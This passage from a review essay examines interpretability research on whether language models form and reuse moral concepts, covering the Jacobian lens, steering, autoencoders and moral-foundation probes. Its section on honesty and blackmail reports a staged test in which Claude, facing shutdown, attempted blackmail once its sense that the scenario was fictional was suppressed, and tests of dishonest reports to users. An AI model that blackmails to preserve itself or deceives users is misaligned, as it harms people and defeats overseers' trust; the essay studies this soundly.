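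The models were not simply guessing, either. The paper's counts imply that at least seven of the nine gave the same answer to 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%. Random guessing would produce that much agreement on 18% of the questions. Yet the models' answers to the questions they agreed on were right only 51% of the time. The models may have shared a preference for option A or option B, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers turned the ETHICS items into two-option questions. In either case, we can learn little from the experiment about whether models can recognise good moral advice.

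It does show that some verdicts depend on more than the facts of the case. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned a right answer 68.2% of the time, GPT-4o 13.1% and Llama-3.1-70B 10.4%. Asking GPT-4o for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised its rate to 34.1%. People also defer to experts, and sometimes should, but someone who has worked out that a killing was unnecessary has a reason to ask what the experts know. These rates may not hold for current systems, because all nine models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the larger ones abandoned right answers much less often than GPT-4o-mini.

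### Labels for teaching and labels for checking

General training has replaced much of what the Norm Bank was for, so a team with a new moral task now seldom has to collect verdicts itself. For example, nobody needs 290,000 judged actions to get a language model to classify running a blender at 5am as bad. Models still learn from verdicts, because their training text includes a vast number of them, many with reasons attached. Companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers.

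Checking whether a model has learned a particular concept still takes labels, but fewer and of a different kind. Nie and colleagues needed 1,550 answers from the public, and they needed two experts to mark the factors. A similar test for self-defence might use 20 stories in six versions each, one that meets all five conditions and five that each fail a different one. Someone who understands the law would have to write these 120 cases, because a version that fails necessity, for example, must still meet the condition of proportion.

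Such a test should also ask more than one question, such as whether the killing was permissible, whether the killer owes compensation and whether a neighbour could have helped. A model that changes its verdict on permissibility whenever a condition fails is sensitive to all five conditions, but it might have learned them separately for that question alone. If it uses one concept to answer all three questions, its answers should change together, even in unusual cases.

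A language model could label the conditions as well, but its labels may contain the same mistakes as the verdicts if both come from the same model, or from models trained on much the same text. For example, a model that never counted an unarmed attacker as a threat could pass the test because the labels would contain the same error.

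## Concepts that language models can report and reuse

Asking a model several questions about the same case gives only indirect evidence that one concept underlies the answers. A more direct test is to change the concept inside the model and see which answers change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the parts of a hidden state that make a model more likely to say a particular word, and found that the model also uses these parts to reason and to answer many kinds of question. The concepts they tested were animals, countries and languages, not self-defence, but their results are the most direct evidence so far that a network can hold a concept in a form that it can both report and reuse.

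### From a hidden state to a list of words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes one hidden state per layer, and it turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. The Jacobian lens estimates what a hidden state in an earlier layer disposes the model to say, either immediately or later on:

1. Take a text, and pick out the hidden state h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t.
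2. Calculate how a very small change in each of its numbers would change each number in the last layer's hidden state, at the same position and at every later one. This table of slopes is a Jacobian.
3. Do the same for many positions in 1,000 texts, and average the tables into one for each layer: J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.
4. To read a new hidden state, multiply it by J(ℓ), convert the result into token scores as the model does with its last hidden state, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

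The slopes are like those used in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the hidden state varies. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 raises the later score for "spider" by 2, and raising the second by 1 lowers that score by 1. The direction for "spider" is then (2, −1), and a hidden state of (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, ignoring a rescaling step.

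A hidden state may affect the next word in a text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging its effects over many texts leaves its general tendency to make the model produce a particular word if a suitable context arises.

Each layer has one direction per token, which is more directions than a hidden state has numbers, so combining enough of them could produce any hidden state. But only about 25 are clearly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of hidden states made from positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a real hidden state accounts for at most 10% of its variation. In roughly the first third of the layers the lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token, so the experiments concentrate on the layers in between.

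Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, because the model's own vocabulary supplies the concepts and their names.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out which animal spins webs. Neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5.

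To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the hidden state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". They then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that each require an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the concept in that step with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

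Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the swap works only because the direction for "ant" already contains a little of the answer "6". They swapped the answers directly and compared where in the network each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using the concept of the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

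They also located the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. Each resulting direction had a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10% to 15% of its variation, and a much larger part outside. They then swapped the parts separately on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
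| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The small part accounted for most of the effect, and the large part had its effect mainly by changing what later appeared in the J-space. This is another reason to be cautious about probes, since they can draw on the large part too.

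In one arithmetic problem, the model calculated with intermediate results instead of just repeating them. While Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

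### Naming a concept and explaining an answer

The lens selects directions by their effect on a model's output, so some connection with verbal reports is expected. Gurnee and colleagues tested how strong this connection is by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" one, the answer changed to "Rugby".

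Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. With more general representations of the same items, swapping only the part inside the J-space succeeded in 59% of trials, while a change of the same size to the part outside it succeeded in only 5%.

A concept in the J-space is therefore explicit in that the model can name it, and a researcher can read the name without asking the model. But a model may name self-defence correctly and still give a false account of how it reached its verdict. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point to earlier work by the same group at Anthropic, in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it added them.

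Mentioning a concept in the prompt is often enough to put its word in the J-space, so the word's presence there does not show that the model has classified the case that way. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a Python-code probe that ignored the J-space hardly changed. That probe did respond to real Python code. Finding "self-defence" in the lens would therefore be little evidence that the model had classified a case as self-defence if the prompt had used the word or asked the model to imagine such a case.

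### One representation, several questions

To test whether one representation serves many tasks, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several prompts about France and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the results:

| Fact about France | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Capital | Beijing |
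| Language | Chinese |
| Continent | Asia |
| Currency | Yuan |

The full experiment had 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps per question. The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Success depended heavily on the category. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, month and animal swaps in a combined 34 of 96, and number swaps in none of 48.

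Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words. Either way, the result for countries does not extend to every concept.

A shared representation of the country is the simpler explanation of 42 successes in 48 trials, but the result doesn't rule out a separate copy for each kind of question. Anthropic argues that if the model kept separate copies, the swap would have changed at most one answer. However, several copies could all overlap with the direction for "France", and one swap would then change them all.

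The prompts also contained the word "France", so the model did not have to infer the concept, just as Guarini's network received "in self-defence" as an input. Another experiment is closer to how an intermediate concept works. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
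|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it has a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

The model infers a category from the text and draws several conclusions from it, much as Ross's owner acquires several rights at once. Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so the concept was present even in the tasks where the model didn't use this representation of it.

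The same might happen with moral verdicts. A model that has read thousands of accounts of self-defence may have learned to call a killing permissible without using the concept, and may use the concept only when someone asks why the killing was permissible or who owes compensation. Changing the concept inside the model would then change its explanation but not its verdict. Even a very good explanation from the model cannot rule this out.

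The line-length experiment is better evidence of reuse in an unfamiliar task. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track the length of each line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. They found the same pattern across 11 passages.

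Probably few people have ever asked a model for the first letter of a line's length, so it probably had no examples of this task to learn from. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the question made knowledge that was in the system available to the system.

### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active word directions from the hidden state at each token, across a range of layers. They spared the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply deleting its answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

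The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, find an answer in a passage, judge sentiment and grammar, and pick the odd one out. It did much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, and fell below an intact Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the heaviest suppression reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

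Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. The written steps could then replace the J-space. They were similar to the intermediate answers that Wies and colleagues' network produced while computing a parity.

The line between tasks that depend on the J-space and tasks that don't is not very clear. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on it, but with the J-space suppressed the model did badly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge without answer options. Language models are also trained heavily on translation. Gurnee and colleagues call a task automatic if the model can still do it under suppression, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will meet that test.

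This matters for moral tests because most ask a model to choose between labels such as "permissible" and "wrong". That is more like judging sentiment than writing a summary, so a model might do well even with its J-space suppressed. A high score would then be weak evidence that the model can work out that a killing was self-defence and draw further conclusions from that. None of the 14 tasks was a moral test of this kind.

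### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has a direction only for a concept that is a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". "Non-combatant" would almost certainly be split too, and "continuous combat function" is already three words. Failing to find such a concept with the lens is therefore no evidence that the model lacks it.

Gurnee and colleagues developed two extensions. The first, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words, including many that are several tokens long. For each word, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers average the model's hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtract the average for other words, and correct for how hidden states normally vary. When they used the resulting directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model changed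 its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. On questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the ordinary lens did much worse on longer concepts.

A researcher could build a template for "non-combatant" in this way by running the model a few hundred times. But someone has to choose the word in advance, and the program that writes the passages has to be able to use it as people do, so the method cannot find a category that nobody has named yet.

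The second extension, the oracle lens, trains additional models to describe a hidden state in free-form phrases. At one point in a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced a phrase about the dose being toxic. It might be able to describe a category that has no name yet, such as people who regularly fight for a group, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, and the phrases captured on average 31% of the (adjusted) variation in the hidden states.

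The ordinary lens could also show an unnamed category as a collection of its members. When the model read a list of animals, the lens showed many animal words, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. A person would still have to recognise what the words had in common, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they sorted their model's errors.

Even a complete list of words would leave out how the concepts are related. "Attack", "knife" and "fear" could all be active both when the killer feared the victim's knife and when the victim feared the killer's, but whether the killing was self-defence depends on who feared whose knife.

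### Replication on open models

Anthropic's researchers produced all the main results, using models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. They have released their code and a demonstration on open models. Anthropic also invited commentaries, and one by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

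*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tried the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The logit lens, an older method that treats each middle layer as if it were the last, showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then body parts such as "legs". This suggests that the readout also works on models other than Claude. But the result comes from one prompt, and the article reports no swap on Gemma, so it confirms that the concept is present and readable, not that the model uses or reuses it.

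The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote the first commentary, judge that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability, which requires that a system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly. They helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study, so they are well placed to assess the comparison but not neutral about it. They also note that the J-space holds fewer separate ideas than the figure of 25 active words suggests. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

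### Honesty, blackmail and self-defence

No experiment in the study swapped an intermediate moral concept and measured the effect on a verdict. To test self-defence, a researcher could describe the case of the woman with the lamp without using the term, swap the concept for "revenge", and see which of the model's answers changed.

Gurnee and colleagues did test a category that affects conduct. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed these and similar words from its hidden states. The model had inferred from the emails that the situation was artificial, and this inference affected its behaviour. Invented moral dilemmas are often just as artificial, so a model's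 verdicts on them may partly depend on the same category.

They came closest to a moral concept in a training experiment. They added a question after each of a set of partly finished tasks, such as "What would be the most honest thing to do?", and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a short reflection on the relevant principles. The model itself wrote the reflections used for training, with extracts from Anthropic's written principles for Claude in its prompt. The training included no examples of how to behave in the tasks.

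They then tested its behaviour without asking for any reflection. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which it had invented a software bug. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Another model graded the answers for dishonesty from 0 to 1:

| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, ethics words removed | After training, ethics words removed |
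|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Because of the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-space during these tests. Something the model learned to answer one kind of question thus affected its behaviour in another, without labelled examples of that behaviour. Removing these and similar words reduced the difference between the trained and untrained models from 0.18 to 0.03 in the first test, but only from 0.33 to 0.25 in the second. The first result is good evidence that the model reused the concepts. In the second test, removing the words also made the untrained model more dishonest, and most of the improvement must have come from something else.

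## Searching language models for moral concepts

Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Claude for words that the model was disposed to output. Other researchers have searched language models for parts that correspond to categories used by psychologists and philosophers, such as care, fairness or obedience to a rule. Most report finding some. But a part that responds to moral sentences may be responding to something that usually comes with them, such as unpleasant events or the word "morally".

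### Adding a direction, splitting a hidden state, copying a component

The simplest tool in this work is steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden state and watching how the output changes. The direction is usually the line between two averages described earlier. For a set A of texts that involve a concept and a set B of texts that don't, it is

v = (1/|A|) Σ h(a) − (1/|B|) Σ h(b)

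Here a runs over the texts in A and b over those in B. Researchers usually scale v to length 1 and then replace a hidden state h with h + αv while the model runs. The size of α sets how far h moves, and a negative α moves it away from the concept.

The vector v includes every average difference between the two sets. In the toy network, the hidden state had one number for self-defence and another for whether the dead man held a weapon. If the self-defence cases average (4, 0.9) and the others average (2, 0.3), then v is (2, 0.6) before scaling, so steering with v also raises the weapon number. The choice of B therefore matters as much as the choice of A.

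A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ(h)·dᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ(h) is how active that feature is in the hidden state h. For any given h, nearly all features have an activity of zero. The constant b is the same for every hidden state. Training uses no labels. After training, a person or a language model names each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, whereas the concepts in a concept bottleneck model are named before training. Nothing in the training makes a feature correspond to a concept that people have.

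Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in a word or two and lead to different answers. Researchers run the model on both, then run it again on the first prompt, replacing one component's output with the output it produced on the second. If the answer moves towards the second prompt's answer, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The component is often an attention head, a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Even a model with a billion weights may have 512 attention heads.

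### Care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity

According to Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for all five in 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The 14 were seven models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version tuned to follow instructions.

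The team collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and, for comparison, as many breaches of ordinary social convention. A language model wrote most of them, and people checked them. For each foundation, they computed a direction v as a difference of means, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Each post's score was v·h, which measures how far its hidden state h extends along v.

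In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled posts scored higher than the comparison posts. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where it was largest. If the scores follow bell curves, the median gap of 0.39 for authority means that a random post about authority outscores a random comparison post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, with a median gap of 0.24, the figure is about 57%. The directions therefore carry some information about the foundations in ordinary writing, but not much, and Yu and colleagues' claim that the models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment" is much too strong.

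The base models already had these directions. Instruction tuning strengthened the one for care in a Llama model and weakened all five in a Qwen model. So a network can form rough versions of these categories without anyone labelling texts as about care or loyalty, although its training text contains many complaints about cruelty and betrayal.

The team then steered the models while they answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, pushing the model along the foundation's direction raised its score for that foundation roughly in proportion to the push, and pushing the other way lowered it. The researchers chose which layer to steer by how well the answers followed the push, which makes the proportionality a little less impressive, but the effect itself is hard to dispute.

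Pushing a model towards care might make it give more weight to suffering when it judges a case, or might only make it agree with sentences about kindness, and a questionnaire about the foundations can't show which. The pushes also shifted the models' answers about political ideology as the theory predicts, since people who value loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be conservative. The models may be reusing one concept in a new task, or the direction for authority may have contained some conservatism from the start, because a difference of means picks up whatever differs between two sets of texts.

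### What six moral directions have in common

Yu and colleagues also see their separate directions as support for the view that morality has several dimensions and does not reduce to harm. The trouble is that texts on five different subjects would give five different directions whichever view was true. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, makes the point precisely: six directions chosen at random span as many dimensions as the six moral ones do. (The sixth foundation is liberty, a later addition to the theory.)

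The angles between the directions are more informative. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation on small open models from Ai2, mainly one with about 1.5 billion parameters, and treated each probe's weights as a direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral directions (sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic). If each moral direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, the shared part makes up about a quarter of its squared length.

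The contrast depends on a good choice of comparison texts. Each sentence, moral or non-moral, was paired with its own neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts. A poorly chosen comparison can therefore make non-moral concepts appear to share more structure than the moral ones did.

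The common part may reflect emotion rather than morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, but sentiment is the only emotional concept among the six non-moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, which is to test several emotional but non-moral concepts, and did not run it.

In another check, the probes were right 51% of the time when the model's weights were still random, and 97% of the time after 5,000 steps of training. The probes therefore could not have reached that accuracy without something the model had learned.

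The samples were very small, though. Each probe had 2,049 parameters, fitted to 32 pairs of sentences and tested on eight. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the directions in a larger model from 30 vignettes published by psychologists, five for each foundation. For the same foundation, the direction from the vignettes and the direction from the original sentences had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. With the same method, directions for *different* foundations from the original sentences had a mean cosine of about 0.4. The direction for "care" therefore depended more than one would hope on the sentences used to compute it, although some of the difference comes from the noise in averaging only five vignettes.

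A final experiment used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Probes distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94% accuracy on average, but each probe was scored at its best layer, on about four test pairs. About 12% of a dilemma's direction (again in squared length) lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% in the planes of unrelated foundations.

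Reblitz-Richardson concludes from the other 88% that the model represents "moral tension itself". Elsewhere the paper attributes most of that 88% to a difference in form, since the dilemmas are short stories and the other moral sentences are plain statements. This second explanation seems more likely. Testing the model on stories about a nurse who faces no conflict would show which explanation is right.

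### Rules and consequences

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a distinction closer to moral philosophy, between judging an act by a rule and judging it by its effects. Each prompt described a situation and asked whether the act was acceptable, either under a given rule or considering the outcomes. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one direction in the hidden states tracked the type of question and another tracked whether the right answer was "acceptable". These directions were almost unrelated, so the models represent the type of question and the right answer largely separately.

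However, the type of question was written in the prompt, just as "in self-defence" was written in Guarini's inputs. A program that only counted words classified the original test questions perfectly, as the probe did. Shi also trained the probe on questions from three of the four sources and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each source in turn. It scored 100%, 90% and 100% on three of the sources and 51.7% on the fourth, where both types of question began with the same words.

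Shi then wrote 32 questions in new wording. The probe classified 19 correctly, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in five. A hand-made list of keywords classified 24 correctly.

Steering along this direction changed the answers more than twice as much as steering in random directions. The model went from four correct answers to seven on ten rule-based questions from the new set, while its answers to ten questions about outcomes stayed the same. Three changed answers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Removing the direction had almost no effect, and on neutral prompts the direction did not predict whether the model reasoned from rules or from outcomes. Shi rightly claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is worded. The direction seems to represent mostly that wording. One that represented rules instead might have been a real step towards intermediate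 concepts.

### Mocking a child and forgetting a tent

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model has to complete, combines several things. It concerns a moral matter, it asks for a judgement by some standard, and it contains the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga and two colleagues separated them with 227 pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version:

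| Standard | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent | 37 |
| Manners | Greeting the host of a party | Avoiding the host | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking them | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting it | 24 |
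| None | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after drought | 40 |

Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated 242 candidate pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on which version was better and on whether the standard was moral, some other norm or none. The raters also scored how much each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence averaged 0.2.

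The study covered 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The researchers measured a model's verdict by adding up the probabilities it gave to next words such as "right" and "good", then subtracting those for words such as "wrong" and "bad". They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the better version to the worse and recorded how much the verdict changed.

An obvious way to find moral heads is to look for those that move moral verdicts more than they move descriptions of things such as the weather. By that test, 442 of the 512 heads in one small Llama model are moral. The real reason is that almost every head had a larger effect on the moral prompts, which also differed from the descriptions in their wording and in the answers they called for. Liga and colleagues corrected for this by giving each head a share of the total:

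share of head h = |effect of h| / (sum of |effect| over all heads)

Suppose an attention head moves the verdict by 0.02 on a moral pair where all the effects add up to 0.2, and by 0.01 on a pair about manners where they add up to 0.1. Its effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 10% for both pairs.

For each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality on an older set of pairs, and compared their share on the new moral pairs with their share on prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it, so in the second case their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs. The researchers also chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs. On the other half, the ratio for these heads was only 1.04 with "morally" in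 the prompt, and heads chosen using the other standards showed about the same bias towards those standards.

The models rely on these heads. Replacing their output with its average reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other standards. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, one of the datasets that went into Delphi, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The heads mattered less consistently when the model had to choose between options A and B, so the finding applies mainly to verdicts given in words such as "good".

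The heads seem to be used to judge whether almost anything that involves a person is good or bad, not just what people do. Their share was the same on phrases such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question, as on prudence and manners, provided the prompt left out "morally".

This is strong evidence against a separate moral mechanism for giving verdicts, at least in models of this size, but it is not evidence against intermediate concepts. A person may understand mocking a child and forgetting a tent in quite different ways and still reach "bad" by the same last step. A concept such as necessity would have to be applied before that step.

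### Features that respond to a word

The autoencoder features came off worse than the heads. In each of 14 autoencoders, Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words such as "typically". For 91 of these features in a small Llama model, the researchers exchanged the endings:

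| Phrase | Last word | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | Its own neutral ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

A phrase about the weather that ends in "morally" activates these features about two-thirds as much as a moral phrase does, and a moral phrase without the word hardly activates them at all. The result held for all 14 autoencoders on the new pairs, where descriptive phrases ending in "morally" produced 70% to 99% of the activity that moral phrases did. Ending the phrase with "socially" instead left about half the activity, and opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced hardly any. The features were responding to a proxy for moral content, the word "morally", which was in every moral prompt the researchers had used to find them.

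The researchers selected other features by comparing moral pairs, which all ended in "morally", with the other standards, and these features did better. In 11 of the 14 autoencoders, descriptive phrases activated them at most 40% as much as moral phrases did.

These autoencoders also missed most of what the features were supposed to explain. Let d be the difference between the hidden states of the two versions of a pair, and d̂ the same difference after the autoencoder has rebuilt both. The researchers measured

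R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

which is 1 if the autoencoder preserves the whole difference, and 0 if it does no better than treating the two versions as identical. On the older moral pairs the median was 0.04. On the new pairs with "morally", it was below zero in 13 of the 14 autoencoders. They rebuilt each hidden state fairly well but lost the small part that distinguishes comforting a child from mocking one. Without "morally" the values were between 0.10 and 0.49. Liga and colleagues trained 13 of the autoencoders themselves, and larger ones might capture more.

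Yu and colleagues had better results with features. They steered with the ten features closest to each foundation's direction, and in 17 of 20 cases the features moved the questionnaire answers more than the original direction did. This is compatible with the weaker results above because adding a feature to a hidden state uses only the feature's direction. Steering can work even if the autoencoder describes hidden states badly or the feature is seldom active when the model judges a case. It therefore shows that a feature can affect an answer, but gives little evidence about whether the model normally uses that feature.

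The names of features need checking too. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe each feature from the texts that activated it most, and people checked the descriptions. Some features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, which are closer to intermediate concepts than "care" is. However, the texts that activate a feature most reveal little about its boundaries. For example, a feature that responds to the word "morally" would activate on many moral texts and could easily be named after a moral concept.

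In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) relied on names of this kind for single units. On 54 moral prompts, about 5% of the units that their software listed had a name related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these typically came third in the list for trolley problems and ninth for broader ethical questions. They changed nothing inside the model, and they rightly decline to conclude from the 5% figure that ethics plays a small part in its answers, since units with no moral name may also help process moral content.

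### Which standard applies

The models in the study by Liga and colleagues could usually identify which standard was at stake. When the researchers had them complete a phrase with "is a matter of", each of the 14 models chose the same standard as the human raters for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

In the eight smallest models, the team used the Jacobian lens to find a direction for words such as "morality" and "ethics". This direction was active even when the prompt contained no question about standards. In seven of the eight models, removing it or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11%. The preference in the other pairs changed less or not at all. So these models contain the category "moral" and use it, though only slightly.

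A classifier could identify the standard 83% of the time from the output of the ten heads that the models rely on for verdicts, and equally well from the output of ten random heads. Information about the standard is spread throughout the network, so finding it in a component with a probe is not evidence that the component has a special role in morality.

The models' hidden states also contain more than the topic of a phrase. The researchers wrote 23 pairs of phrases that describe nearly the same scene in nearly the same words, but only one phrase in each pair describes wronging somebody else. For example, one pair contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. A separate classifier, trained only on the models' hidden states for the main pairs, picked out the phrase about wronging somebody else 90% of the time.

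An effect of 2% to 11% is small, but removing this category was never likely to have a large effect. A person can see that mocking a child is worse than comforting it without first deciding that the matter is one of morals rather than manners. But whether a killing was necessary can settle the verdict, so if a model uses the concept of necessity, removing that concept should do far more damage.

### Earlier findings after these controls

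The evidence still supports the claim that language models contain information about moral categories. Liga and colleagues could read the category in all 14 of their models, using pairs that controlled for wording much better than earlier pairs had. Yu and colleagues had also compared moral foundations with breaches of convention, which is the right sort of comparison.

Steering results need more careful interpretation. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from the better and worse versions of the pairs about tents, hosts, hedges and statistics, and added it to the hidden states of moral prompts. This raised the moral verdicts in all 14 models, by between 40% and 240% of the usual difference between the two versions of a pair. A direction with no moral content can therefore change moral answers. To interpret a direction labelled "care", one would want to know whether it changes answers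 about cruelty more than answers about tents.

The common part of Reblitz-Richardson's six directions may be the same general sense of good and bad. Repeating the comparison with prudence, manners, taste and evidence as the non-moral concepts would test this, and it would take little compute, since the whole original study ran on a laptop. If those four also had a mean cosine near 0.26, the common part would not be specific to morality.

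Shi's direction for rules fares worst, because a list of keywords had already outperformed it. All of this work is also limited to models whose weights researchers can access. The largest model in these studies has 70 billion parameters, the controls were run only on models of up to 14 billion, and the leading models of 2026 may be organised differently.

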